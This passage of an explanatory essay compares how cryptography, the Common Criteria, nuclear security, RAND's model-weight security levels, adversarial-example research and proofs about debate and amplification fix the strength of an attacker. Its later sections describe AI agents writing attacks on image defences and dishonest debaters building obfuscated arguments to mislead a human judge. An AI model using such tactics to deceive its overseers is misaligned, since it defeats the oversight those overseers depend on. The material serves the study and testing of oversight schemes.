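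In November, Anthropic announced a quantum algorithm for problems on structured lattices, like those ML-KEM uses. As the structured parts get larger, the computation it needs grows much more slowly than that of earlier attacks. But ML-KEM keeps these parts small and becomes stronger by adding more of them. According to *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) by CIRG, a group of cryptographers who review such findings, using the algorithm against ML-KEM-512 would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The best previously known attacks need vastly less computation. In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advised ML-KEM's users to do nothing for now, though he thought cryptographers should reassess its key strengths.

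In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said that the weaknesses had always existed, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods and plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027.

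Three days earlier, the US National Security Agency had told operators of national security systems to speed up the same move, according to *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026). *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of the internet company Cloudflare, who had been briefed and advised people to assume that the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic curves. Outsiders know that some older estimates are probably too high, but they can't calculate new ones.

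An estimate of an attacker's effort needs a date and a cost model. For example, in April 2022, the best attack on Kyber-512 known to MATZOV took about 2¹³⁷ bit operations, not counting memory access. Shortening this to "Kyber-512 has 137 bits of security" makes it too vague to use in a comparison. Ranking Kyber-512 against another scheme requires an estimate for that scheme from about the same date, under the same cost model.

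Even then, researchers may have studied one scheme much more closely than the other. CIRG asked AI companies to publish the attacks that worked, as well as which systems resisted their attacks and how much effort they put into attacking each one. Without that information, a scheme that few people have tried to break can look as strong as one that has survived years of attempts.

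## How do security engineers set one attacker for a whole system or industry?

NIST could measure attacks on ciphers in gates because those attacks are almost entirely computation. Attacking a payment terminal, a nuclear site or an AI company may also take skill, inside information, equipment and time near the target. Security engineers therefore write one official description of the attacker and apply it to many products or sites.

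### Attack potential in the Common Criteria

The Common Criteria is an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as firewalls and smart cards. The Canadian government's Cyber Centre explains in *Common Criteria* that a developer hires an accredited laboratory to test its product, a national body oversees the work, and all member countries recognise the certificate. Cyprus became the 36th member in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*.

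Evaluators look for ways to break the product and rate each one by its attack potential, which is roughly the effort an attacker needs to find a weakness and exploit it. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022) assigns points for five factors, including these:

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for up to a week, 4 for up to a month, 10 for up to three months, 19 for more than six months |
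| Expertise | 0 for a layman, 3 for a proficient person, 6 for an expert, 8 for experts in several fields |
| Knowledge of the product | 0 for public information, 3 for restricted, 7 for sensitive, 11 for critical (known to only a few people) |
| Opportunity | 0 for unlimited access, 1 if the attack needs less than a day's access, 4 for less than a month, 10 for a month or more |
| Equipment | 0 for standard, 4 for specialised, 7 for bespoke, 9 for several bespoke kinds |

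The evaluator adds up the points and compares the total with the level of resistance, from 1 to 5, that the product is supposed to have.

| Total | Attack potential | Levels the product fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | Basic | all |
| 10–13 | Enhanced-Basic | 3, 4 and 5 |
| 14–19 | Moderate | 4 and 5 |
| 20–24 | High | 5 |
| 25 or more | Beyond High | none |

Suppose an expert (6 points) breaks a payment terminal after three weeks' work (4). The attack requires specialised equipment (4), design documents that the manufacturer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement (3) and a week's access to the terminal (4). It scores 21 points in total, so the terminal fails level 5. If evaluators find no easier attack, the terminal meets level 4, which requires a product to withstand every attack that scores 19 points or less. Each level therefore works much like a capability bound, except that it also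 limits access.

The rating can change even if the product doesn't. If the expert publishes a program that lets anyone repeat the attack in an afternoon with an ordinary laptop, the attack keeps only its point for brief access, and the terminal fails every level. Since 2019, Common Criteria certificates have expired after five years unless someone extends them, but a product can become vulnerable much sooner. In July 2026, the Cyber Centre advised users of a certified Cisco router to install a newer version because of a vulnerability, and noted that the newer version had no certificate.

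Evaluators also need judgement to assign the points. Common Criteria gives the example of a terminal that accepts a code of at least four digits, all different and not in sequence. A four-digit code has 5,026 possible values, so an attacker needs 2,513 guesses on average. The terminal locks for an hour after six failures but resets its count every five minutes, which allows 60 guesses an hour and a successful attack in about 42 hours. The methodology puts the total at 1, for an attack that takes a layman a few days with "easy" access. But in its own table, a few days' work and easy access score 1 each, which makes 2. Easy access is also supposed to mean less than a day, not 42 hours, so a strict evaluator might arrive at 5. The terminal fails every level on any of these totals, but a difference of four points could change the verdict on a stronger product.

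A single total can hide important differences between attackers. For example, the easiest attack on product A might take a layman more than six months, with no special knowledge, access or equipment. The easiest attack on product B might take experts in several fields only a day, but require a secret that a handful of employees know. Both attacks would score 19, so the products would get the same rating. Yet a customer who worries about disloyal employees should prefer A, and one who worries about patient amateurs should prefer B. The invented schemes P and Q posed the same problem, because one failed against an AI that could coordinate and the other against an AI that could plan far ahead. Adding up points means deciding in advance how much time counts as much as a secret, and Common Criteria acknowledges that its values are "not mathematically proven".

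The scale also varies between kinds of product. For smart cards, evaluators score the work of discovering an attack separately from the work of repeating it. A slide from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body, shows that time can contribute up to 19 points on the general scale, but up to 6 for discovery and 10 for repetition on the smart-card scale. A total of 21 on one scale therefore isn't comparable to 21 on the other. Products also receive an overall grade from EAL1 to EAL7, but a higher grade doesn't always mean a stronger attacker. In the table that Common Criteria (2025) published with its latest corrections, EAL2 and EAL3 require the same level of resistance, as do EAL6 and EAL7. The higher grade in each pair has stricter requirements in areas such as design documents and testing.

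The standards bodies ISO and IEC, which publish the same methodology, issued a revised edition in May 2026. Their working group, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3 (2026), has started a project to apply attack potential to deep learning.

### The design basis threat in nuclear security

A design basis threat is an official description of the attackers that a nuclear site must be able to defeat. In the United States, the Department of Energy writes one for government-owned sites, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission writes others for commercial sites. These secret documents cover how many attackers might come and what they could do. Sites prepare with fences, alarms, armed guards and procedures such as the two-person rule, which prevents anyone from reaching weapons-grade material unobserved. The agencies check these defences through inspections and force-on-force tests, in which mock terrorists attack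 the site and its guards try to stop them.

Some commercial sites hold the same types of weapons-grade material as government sites, so the two agencies long tried to keep their security requirements comparable. For this reason, NRC added requirements for its sites in 2000. After the attacks of September 2001, both agencies required their sites to defend against a stronger attacker, but they did not choose the same one. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, described the difference in a classified report in February 2007 and published a summary, *Nuclear Security* (2007), that September.

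GAO gave three main reasons for the difference. DOE relied on the Postulated Threat, a document prepared by intelligence and security agencies, which NRC helped prepare but didn't think applied to commercial sites. NRC also limited its own threat to what a private guard force could reasonably be expected to defeat, and held that federal, state and local governments were responsible for stopping anything worse. Finally, the two agencies had stopped fully sharing classified information about how terrorists might misuse the material.

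The public summary doesn't show how far apart the threats were. *U.S. Nuclear Sites Lack Security, GAO Confirms*, a commentary in The Hill, claimed that two commercial sites that make fuel for the navy's reactors were preparing for about half as many attackers as DOE's sites were, and for far less lethal weapons. If that was right, a DOE site that could defeat its own threat could probably have defeated NRC's too, but a commercial site that passed its tests might still have lost to the attackers DOE planned for.

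GAO recommended one common threat for all sites with this material, and both agencies refused. Commenting on a draft of the February report, NRC said that protection should depend on how terrorists might misuse the material at each site. GAO answered that all these sites held significant quantities of weapons-grade material and so should have the same level of protection. In a letter to Congress in October, after the public summary came out, NRC (2007) argued that the sites vary widely and that weapons-grade material comes in many forms, which carry different risks and attract attackers to different degrees. It also objected that the Postulated Threat was a Defense Department document and did not represent the intelligence community at large.

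NRC's argument about the material is reasonable, since terrorists might send a larger force to steal something easier to turn into a bomb. But the limits of a private guard force have no bearing on how many attackers will come.

The agencies did agree to work together on mock attacks and computer modelling. NRC also kept working on rules that would let guards at commercial sites use heavier weapons, and said that both commercial sites had already gained more authority through their state governments. In 2008, GAO raised a similar concern about research reactors. It asked NRC to reassess the consequences of an attack with assumptions that better reflected the range of expert opinion, and NRC again disagreed in several areas.

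### RAND's classes of attacker

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learned in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, studied how to protect them. They identified 38 distinct ways to attack and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker, according to a co-author's company, Irregular, in its own *Securing AI Model Weights*. They then defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, to match the attackers. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, a company at SL1 can stop amateurs, one at SL3 can stop cybercrime syndicates or insiders, and one at SL5 can withstand even a state that has made it a priority target.

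Others have since turned the top level into detailed requirements. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), developed with AI companies and government partners, adds to a NIST catalogue of security controls. The goal is defences that "could plausibly thwart" the top-priority operations of the world's most capable cyber institutions, which have state-level infrastructure and expertise years ahead of what is publicly known. Some of the requirements depart significantly from current practice. It is easier to audit a company against a list of controls than against a description of an attacker, but a company could implement every control and still be vulnerable to an attack the drafters didn't foresee.

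RAND has also applied the scale to algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. A thief may be able to learn one from a brief conversation or a glance at a screen, so *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to attack, and its defences rely heavily on limiting how many people know the whole of an insight. It defines five new security levels but matches them to the same scale of attackers. A company can therefore compare what it would take to protect its weights and its research ideas from the same state attacker, even though the defences are very different.

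The classes describe attackers by their means, but what an attacker can achieve with given means changes over time. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo's proposal for a national effort to reach SL5, warns that AI models will increasingly empower attackers with fewer resources. A criminal gang might then be able to carry out an attack that only a state could in 2024. RAND could keep its definitions of the attackers, but it would need to revise its estimates of which attacks each class can carry out.

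### What each description leaves open

| | Common Criteria | Design basis threat | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resources | time and equipment, in points | size and capabilities of the attacking force | from amateurs to the most capable states |
| Knowledge | expertise and knowledge of the product, in points | details secret | at the top, expertise years ahead of the public |
| Access | time with the product or number of copies, in points | details secret | depends on the method of attack |
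| Insiders | no separate factor, though secret knowledge adds points | details secret, but the two-person rule guards against them | in the third class |
| Left to judgement | how to score each attack | which threats governments must stop instead of the site | which attacks each class can manage, and which class to defend against |

The Common Criteria specifies most explicitly what an attack requires, and it allows for differences in access. If a system changes its keys every week and an attack takes two weeks, the evaluator can rule that attack out, however skilled the attacker. The evaluator also has to find the easiest attack. The Common Criteria notes that several weaknesses, each hard to exploit alone, may be much easier to exploit together.

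### Can officials choose an attacker to fit the budget?

Defending against a stronger attacker costs more, so whoever pays for the defence has a reason to describe a weaker attacker. GAO raised this concern about nuclear power plants in 2006, when it urged NRC to remove the appearance that it had based changes to the threat on what the industry considered feasible to defend against. NRC later quoted the same report in its own defence, because GAO had also called the process "generally logical and well-defined" and said that trained staff based their recommendations on what terrorists had shown they could do.

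A regulator can first describe the likely attackers and then decide which of them a site must stop. Budgets should affect only the second step, where they matter because no site can prepare for every conceivable attack. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues separate the steps in a framework they call "conditional rather than prescriptive". It describes the protection a company would probably need against a given class of attacker and leaves the company to decide what is worth protecting. A company that can't afford the highest level can choose a lower one without denying that stronger attackers exist. The NRC combined the two steps when it limited its design basis threat to attackers that private guards could handle. As a result, someone who knows only that a site meets that threat can't tell whether the likely attackers are weak or the government has agreed to deal with the strong ones.

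Several arrangements make it harder to choose a convenient attacker. Under the Common Criteria, a technical community can write the requirements for a whole class of products, so individual developers don't choose their own attackers. The developer still pays the laboratory, but a national body supervises the evaluation and publishes the result. In the nuclear case, intelligence agencies wrote a threat assessment that the regulators could use, and an outside auditor compared the regulators' versions. Mock attacks can test whether a site can defeat the official threat, but they can't show that the threat is too weak.

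Secrecy makes outside scrutiny harder. The watchdog group POGO complained in its *GAO Report* that the agencies took six months to agree on releasing four pages of a 40-page report. Security engineers have good reasons not to tell terrorists exactly how many attackers a site can repel, but those reasons don't apply to imaginary AIs in a worst-case analysis. A team designing an alignment scheme also has a motive to assume a weak adversary, but it can let its rivals read the assumption and object to it before anyone tests the scheme.

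## What went wrong when defences for image classifiers were tested against weak attacks?

Specifying what an attacker can do doesn't guarantee that anyone tests a defence properly against that attacker. By 2018, researchers working on defences for image classifiers largely agreed on the attacker's capabilities, but they kept publishing defences that failed once someone attacked them more carefully.

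The attacker tries to produce an adversarial example, an input designed to make a model err. This is usually a picture altered so slightly that people still see a cat but the classifier reports something else. The standard threat model caps how far each colour value may move, which is the kind of limit that Risse and colleagues varied. Colour values run from 0 to 255, so a limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change a red value of 100 to anything from 92 to 108. The attacker may change every value by this much at once, and a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 of them (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Researchers usually assume that the attacker also knows the classifier's internal parameters and how the defence works.

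Researchers score a defence by its robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that the classifier gets right however an attacker alters them within the limit. Calculating this exactly is impractical for large models, so they run an attack and count the pictures the classifier still gets right. The count can be too high but not too low, because a better attack might have fooled the classifier more often. Two defences with the same threat model can therefore be tested unequally if only one of them faces an attack designed for it.

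### The same limit with different attacks

Most attacks use the gradient, which measures how the classifier's error would change if each colour value rose slightly. The attacker nudges every value in the direction that increases the error, moves any that have passed the limit back to the limit, and repeats this many times.

Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each colour value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a value of 0.66 on a scale from 0 to 1 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Most small changes in colour don't change the row, so the gradient is zero and the attacker can't use it to decide how to change the picture. The designers wrote an attack for this encoding and trained the classifier on the pictures it produced. They reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when each colour value could change by at most 0.031, or about 8/255.

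Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked the same defence under the same limit. They ran each picture through the real encoding but calculated the gradient as if the encoding's steps were smooth ramps. Accuracy fell to 30%, compared with 47% in their tests for ordinary adversarial training without the encoding. The designers' figure had made the encoding look like a large improvement, but it made the classifier easier to fool. The classifier had trained on pictures from the designers' weaker attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

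Athalye and colleagues recommend testing every defence with an adaptive attack. The attacker designs this attack after the defence is fully specified, using everything known about the defence, and is limited only by the threat model. The attacker therefore has the same freedom as a breaker who studies an alignment scheme before choosing an AI from the agreed class.

They also see no point in capping the attacker's computation at a low level. If fooling one classifier takes a second and fooling another takes ten seconds, the second is no more robust. Cryptographers can rely on limits to an attacker's computation because breaking a good cipher takes more than anyone could obtain.

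### The re-tests of 2018 and 2020

Thermometer encoding was one of nine defences from a single conference that Athalye and colleagues examined. The designers of each had claimed, without mathematical proof, that it withstood an attacker with full knowledge. Seven of the nine made the gradient useless, for instance by adding randomness. Athalye and colleagues defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two defences, which withstood the attacks, were forms of adversarial training.

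By 2020, the designers of almost every new defence tested it with an adaptive attack. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) selected thirteen defences from leading conferences, twelve for images and one for speech, and defeated them all. The table gives some results from both studies at a limit of about 8/255. The resizing defence was tested on ImageNet, which has larger photographs, and the others on CIFAR-10.

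| Defence | Re-tested by | Accuracy the designers reported | Accuracy after the re-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | Athalye and colleagues | 80% | 30% |
| "Purifying" pictures before classifying them | Athalye and colleagues | 46% | 9% |
| Randomly resizing and padding pictures | Athalye and colleagues | 33% | 0% |
| Keeping only the largest signals in each layer, with adversarial training | Tramèr and colleagues | 50% | 0.16% |
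| Combining networks through an error-correcting code | Tramèr and colleagues | 57% | under 5% |
| Blending each picture with others | Tramèr and colleagues | about 57% | 44% |
| Detectors trained on attacked pictures | Tramèr and colleagues | 55% | 37% |

Some defences kept part of their accuracy, but even a moderate fall could remove the whole benefit. For example, the classifier that blended pictures would have scored 42.5% without any blending.

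Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques. Designers had often reused an attack that defeated some earlier defence without adapting it to their own, or had stopped too soon. One team trained several networks to disagree with each other, so that a single altered picture would be less likely to fool them all. The team let its attack take only ten steps. Tramèr and colleagues kept the limit on colour changes at 0.01 and improved the attack bit by bit:

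| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| as the designers ran it | 48% |
| steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| three attempts at each picture | 7% |
| a different kind of attack on the pictures that survived | 5% |
| the different attack, repeated | 0% |

Every row has the same threat model. If a rival defence had scored 30% against a thorough attack, it would have looked worse than this one, which scored 48% against a weaker attack, even though the rival was far better. The same could happen in experiments on oversight schemes if one team tried harder than another to make its AI cheat.

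### Impossible results

If a defence scores higher against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one, the test has missed the stronger attacker's best attack. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) call this pattern "hardness inversion" in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. It occurred with a defence called thermometer encoding, where accuracy was 80% under the designers' own attack, which had full access to the classifier, but fell to 67% on images prepared using a different classifier.

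The error-correcting code defence had a reported accuracy of nearly 40% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.5. That limit lets an attacker turn every picture the same plain grey, so a classifier would have to give them all the same label and would be right for only about one picture in ten. Tramèr and colleagues took the higher reported accuracy as a sign that the attack had malfunctioned, and found that the defence's calculations were numerically unstable.

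These checks can expose a flawed test, but a defence that passes them may still fail against an attack that nobody has tried. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that adaptive attacks can't be automated, because no single strategy would have defeated all thirteen defences. If so, a defence's score depends partly on who attacks it.

### RobustBench

In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) tried to reduce this dependence with a public leaderboard. It fixes the limit at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, and tests every classifier with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Three follow the gradient, and the fourth uses only the classifier's outputs. Each attack runs only on the pictures for which the previous attacks failed.

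A standard attack compares defences fairly only if it suits all of them. RobustBench therefore excludes classifiers whose gradient is generally zero, those that behave randomly, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they label a picture. Croce and colleagues admit that this may bias the leaderboard, because some of the excluded defences may work. They preferred a reliable ranking of fewer defences, and said they would lift the restrictions if someone found a standard way to test the rest.

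The leaderboard's maintainers also accept results from adaptive attacks, because designers know AutoAttack in advance and could end up with defences that resist it and little else. If another attack lowers a classifier's accuracy further, the leaderboard shows that figure too. For one classifier, the designers had claimed 52.4% accuracy under attack. AutoAttack found 18.5%, and simply restarting one of its four attacks 30 times lowered the figure to 7.4%. The outputs-only attack had done much better than the gradient attacks on this classifier (a hardness inversion), and AutoAttack now gives a warning when this happens.

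In an early version of the leaderboard, the best CIFAR-10 classifier had a robust accuracy of 66.6%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) surveyed the 98 CIFAR-10 classifiers from 2018 to 2024 listed at the same limit, and the best score under the standard attack was 75.28%. Since the limit and the attack stayed the same, the difference is good evidence of progress, at least against this attacker.

A comparison can easily go wrong even with the limit fixed. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports 76.63% for a classifier with random behaviour, also on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. That is higher than 75.28%, but it was measured with a version of AutoAttack for randomised models, and RobustBench wouldn't admit the classifier, so the two figures don't show which classifier is more robust. The paper also claims a lead of 5.34 percentage points over the best earlier randomised defence tested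 with the same version of AutoAttack, though it notes that the defences it compares differ in design, computation and the exact attack used.

### Does anyone attack like this?

Gilmer and colleagues objected to the threat model itself. They found well over fifty papers that used much the same rules: the attacker is given a randomly chosen input and may change it only slightly. They could not find a convincing real case in which the change had to be undetectable. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can put a bag over the sign or knock it down. People who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match have to get past software that recognises the broadcast, but they can crop the picture because their viewers won't mind losing the edges. Spammers make their images from scratch.

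The limit is also a poor measure of what people notice. Moving a picture sideways by one pixel hardly changes how it looks, but it can change many colour values by far more than 8/255.

Croce and colleagues consider withstanding small changes to an image necessary for security, though not sufficient, since a stronger attacker can make small changes too. In their guide to testing, Carlini and colleagues argue that robustness matters even without malicious attackers, because it measures a kind of progress that ordinary accuracy misses. Classifiers can outperform people on ordinary pictures and still do no better than random guessing under attack.

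Gilmer and colleagues accepted that motive but criticised papers that claimed to improve security. A simple shared limit on the attacker lets researchers rank defences and see whether the field is advancing, but a high rank doesn't show that a product is safe from the people likely to attack it.

Resistance to tiny alterations may not even show that a classifier is better. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that anyone should want a stop-sign detector that resists such alterations but misreads ordinary signs more often. Bunzel's survey suggests that this trade-off is common. On CIFAR-10, classifiers defended against alterations of up to 8/255 were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered pictures than undefended classifiers of the same or similar design.

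Researchers can broaden the threat model and still all use the same one. MultiRobustBench ranks CIFAR-10 classifiers on nine types of attack, including some that warp or recolour the picture, at 20 strengths each. It ranks them separately on average and worst-case performance, so users still have to decide which kind of robustness they need.

### Language models as targets and as attackers

Seven years after Gilmer and colleagues asked for more realistic problems, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position* that realistic problems had made progress harder to measure. They argue that language models have made security research harder to define, solve and evaluate. Safeguards on language models have no accepted counterpart to the 8/255 limit, so researchers can't easily hold the attacker constant when comparing safeguards.

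Scoring is also harder, because a classifier's label is either right or wrong but free-form text needs a judge. Researchers often use another language model as the judge. That model makes its own mistakes, and a method built on a similar model may score well because it shares them. Companies also update their models without announcing it, so two teams that believe they tested the same system may have tested different ones.

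Privacy researchers ask whether an outsider can tell that a model trained on a particular item, and even this simple question can become unclear. With CIFAR-10, they can train a second classifier without one picture and compare the two. But a language model may know much of the plot of *Harry Potter* from reviews and encyclopedia articles without having trained on the book, and training a second model to check would be far too expensive.

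Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the field has moved from toy problems to real ones. They agree that showing a real weakness is useful even if nobody can measure it precisely, but for scientific progress they recommend small, formally defined problems, such as the one with a limit on colour changes. They note that researchers have failed to solve even that problem after a decade, and they see little hope for vaguer problems if the precise ones can't be solved. Their case rests on argument and examples. They grant that newer models may well be harder to attack on average, but they doubt that the worst case has improved much.

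Language models may also make tests fairer by carrying out the attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, gave AI agents the papers and code for published image defences and asked them to write attacks. The best agent defeated 21% of the 51 real implementations. Another defeated only 13% of these, but 75% of a set of simplified versions written as teaching exercises. These results date from early 2025, and AI systems have since found new attacks on cryptographic schemes, so current agents would probably do better. Testers could give the same agent the same amount of time against every defence, which would remove some of the differences in skill and effort between human attackers, though the agent might still be better at attacking some kinds of defence than others.

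## How strong do the proofs about debate and amplification assume the AIs to be?

Researchers can attack an image classifier today, but not yet a scheme for supervising AIs more capable than any that exist. Some people who work on scalable oversight (methods that let weaker judges supervise AIs on tasks the judges can't check unaided) therefore prove theorems about their schemes. As in cryptography, each theorem depends on an assumption about how much the parties can compute.

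### Debate and amplification

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate, a method in which two AIs argue in front of a human judge. Each AI states an answer to a question, and the two then take turns making short statements. The judge picks the AI that gave the most true and useful information, and training rewards each AI for winning.

In a debate about where to go on holiday, Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until one of them has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one of many possible lines of argument, but if both debaters choose their statements as well as possible, that line is evidence about the rest, just as a single game between two strong Go players is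 evidence about which opening move is better. The method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues regard as a question for experiments.

In amplification, a person answers questions with the help of a model, which can answer subquestions. Developers train the model to give the same answers as the assisted person. As the model improves, the assisted person gives better answers, which the model then learns to imitate. If training worked perfectly, each answer would be built from answers to subquestions, which would be built from answers to further subquestions, so a person doing a little work at a time could direct an enormous computation.

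### How far can a judge's reach extend?

Complexity theory sorts problems by the resources needed to solve them as they get larger. Four of its classes matter most here:

- **P** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, such as sorting a list.
- **NP** contains the problems where an algorithm can check the evidence for a "yes" in polynomial time. Finding a factor of a large number may be very hard, but checking one that somebody else has found takes a single division.
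- **PSPACE** contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Perfect play in a game like Go is an example, if the rules limit the number of moves.
- **NEXP** is like NP, except that the evidence may be exponentially long and take exponential time to check.

Each class includes the ones before it, and researchers generally assume that PSPACE is much larger than P.

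Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm and ask which problems debate could solve. A judge working alone can solve the problems in P. If one AI offers evidence for the judge to check, they can solve the problems in NP. With two debaters, Alice wins if she can make a statement to which Bob has no good reply, meaning there is a statement *x* such that for every reply *y* the judge accepts. A third statement adds another "there is", a fourth adds another "for every", and so on. Such alternating formulas were already known to capture exactly the problems in PSPACE, provided that their length can grow polynomially with the question. Debate with optimal play and a polynomial-time judge can therefore solve any problem in PSPACE.

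For example, suppose Alice says how many prime numbers there are below a billion. She also has to say how many are in the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for one of the halves must be wrong too, and Bob points to that half. Alice splits that half the same way, and after about 30 splits a single number remains. The judge only has to add, subtract and check whether that number is prime.

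However, Alice must first know the right total. For numbers of up to 1,000 binary digits, the debate would take about a thousand rounds, but finding the total would take roughly 2⁵⁰⁰ steps with the best method that Irving and colleagues cite. They call their complexity results "analogies only" and don't expect practical AIs to solve everything in PSPACE. They wanted to show that human supervision need not limit an AI's abilities.

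*Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) later made the judge's task even easier. In its protocol, Alice writes down the result of every step in a computation, and Bob points to one step that he says is wrong. For a circuit of about a million gates (2²⁰), the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob chose and three more to check it. The paper proves that for any problem debate can decide efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length. The theorem assumes that both debaters are all-powerful, so it counts only the judge's time.

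### A ranking by complexity class

In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger (2020) extended this kind of analysis to other proposals. He ranked them by the largest class that anyone had proved they could reach, and soon had to correct the list. The ranking also uses EXP, which lies between PSPACE and NEXP and contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, and R, which contains every problem that a computer program can decide.

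| Class | First version | Corrected version |
|---|---|---|
| P | imitating a person | imitating a person |
| PSPACE | debate, amplification, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling | debate |
| EXP | market making | market making, amplification, approval-based amplification, recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | debate with cross-examination | debate with cross-examination |
| R | amplification with pointers, market making with pointers | amplification with pointers, market making with pointers |

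Approval-based amplification and recursive reward modelling both train a model on evaluations from a person who has a model's help. In market making, one model predicts what a person will conclude, and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. Cross-examination lets a debater question separate copies of the opponent, which must answer consistently without knowing what the other copies said. Pointers are references to stored text that let a person work with documents far too long to read.

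In the first proof for amplification, the person carries out one step of a computation and passes the computation's entire memory to the model, which does the next step in the same way. The memory has to be small enough for a person to copy, so this proof covers only PSPACE. In the corrected proof, the person asks the model about one memory cell at a time, such as what cell 40 contains at step 9,000. The answer depends on a few cells at the previous step, and the questions stay short even if the computation is very long. In a computation of 2¹⁰⁰ steps, any step number has at most 101 binary digits.

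Three proposals moved up the ranking although nobody had changed them. Hubinger had warned that each position is only a lower bound, so a low position may just mean that nobody has found a better proof. Market making briefly ranked above amplification only because Hubinger had not yet applied the same proof technique to both.

All the proofs assume that the human can reliably solve any problem in P and nothing harder, that the human can consult the model during training, and that the training procedure and the models are arbitrarily strong. A proposal reaches a complexity class if the human has some strategy that would make every optimal model answer every problem in the class correctly. The human must know that the model is optimal, but doesn't have to be able to check its answers.

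Hubinger therefore assumed an equally strong AI for every proposal. But that assumption could still be wrong, and readers quickly questioned whether such an AI could exist.

### Could anyone build an optimal model?

One commenter argued that existing safety arguments for these proposals don't establish that any AI trained in these ways would be safe. The arguments cover only behaviour at equilibrium, when no model can improve its score by changing its behaviour. At equilibrium, the proposals would solve problems outside P. According to the commenter, nobody can build a machine that does this in practice, so nobody can build one that behaves as the equilibrium requires.

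Another commenter replied that this takes the classes too literally. If humans could solve every problem in P and machines could solve nothing else, no machine could ever solve a problem that humans can't. Complexity classes describe how the computation needed to solve a problem grows with its size, whereas people have fixed limits. A person can solve a small instance of an NP-complete problem, one of the hardest kind in NP, but can't multiply a trillion numbers together, although that is in P. The commenter treats the human in the proofs as an analogy and thinks it is still useful to know what an optimal model would do. The commenter also trusts a learning algorithm more if there is a proof that it would reach the best policy given unlimited data and computation.

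Hubinger agreed that the proofs are something like analogies, and accepted that arguments about the equilibrium don't necessarily apply to real models. He didn't think this necessarily counted against a proposal, but said the proposal would also need guarantees that hold away from the equilibrium.

These replies defend the theorems better than they defend the ranking. If the classes are only analogies, a proof that one proposal reaches EXP and another PSPACE gives little reason to expect the first to work better with an AI of any particular size. One commenter also complained that many of the proofs simulate a general-purpose computer step by step, which is not how anybody expects to use these methods. The original debate proof is more informative because its debaters narrow down a disagreement, as the method's supporters hope real debaters will.

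### Obfuscated arguments

Experiments with people showed that optimal play mattered in practice. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates between people, with human judges, many of them about physics problems. A dishonest debater could often build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

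A simple illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. The honest debater says that the number has prime factors smaller than itself, and gives a proof based on a reliable test. The dishonest debater says that it has none, picks a number X, and claims that no such factor lies below X and none lies above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but a debater who could always tell which one to challenge could factor the number. The honest debater may therefore only be able to say that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the honest proof.

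The judge then sees two long arguments in which almost every step looks correct when checked. If an argument has a thousand steps and only one is wrong, checking ten at random will find the mistake 1% of the time.

Barnes and Christiano didn't think this trick would fool a judge, because the honest debater could explain why mistakes are easier to find in one argument than in the other. They were more worried about the physics questions, where a dishonest debater can keep adding relevant subclaims. Each subclaim would probably be true if the dishonest answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong. After enough of these, the debater has probably collected several false claims that can support almost any conclusion. The judge can't reject every long argument that depends on all of its steps, because honest arguments can also be like that.

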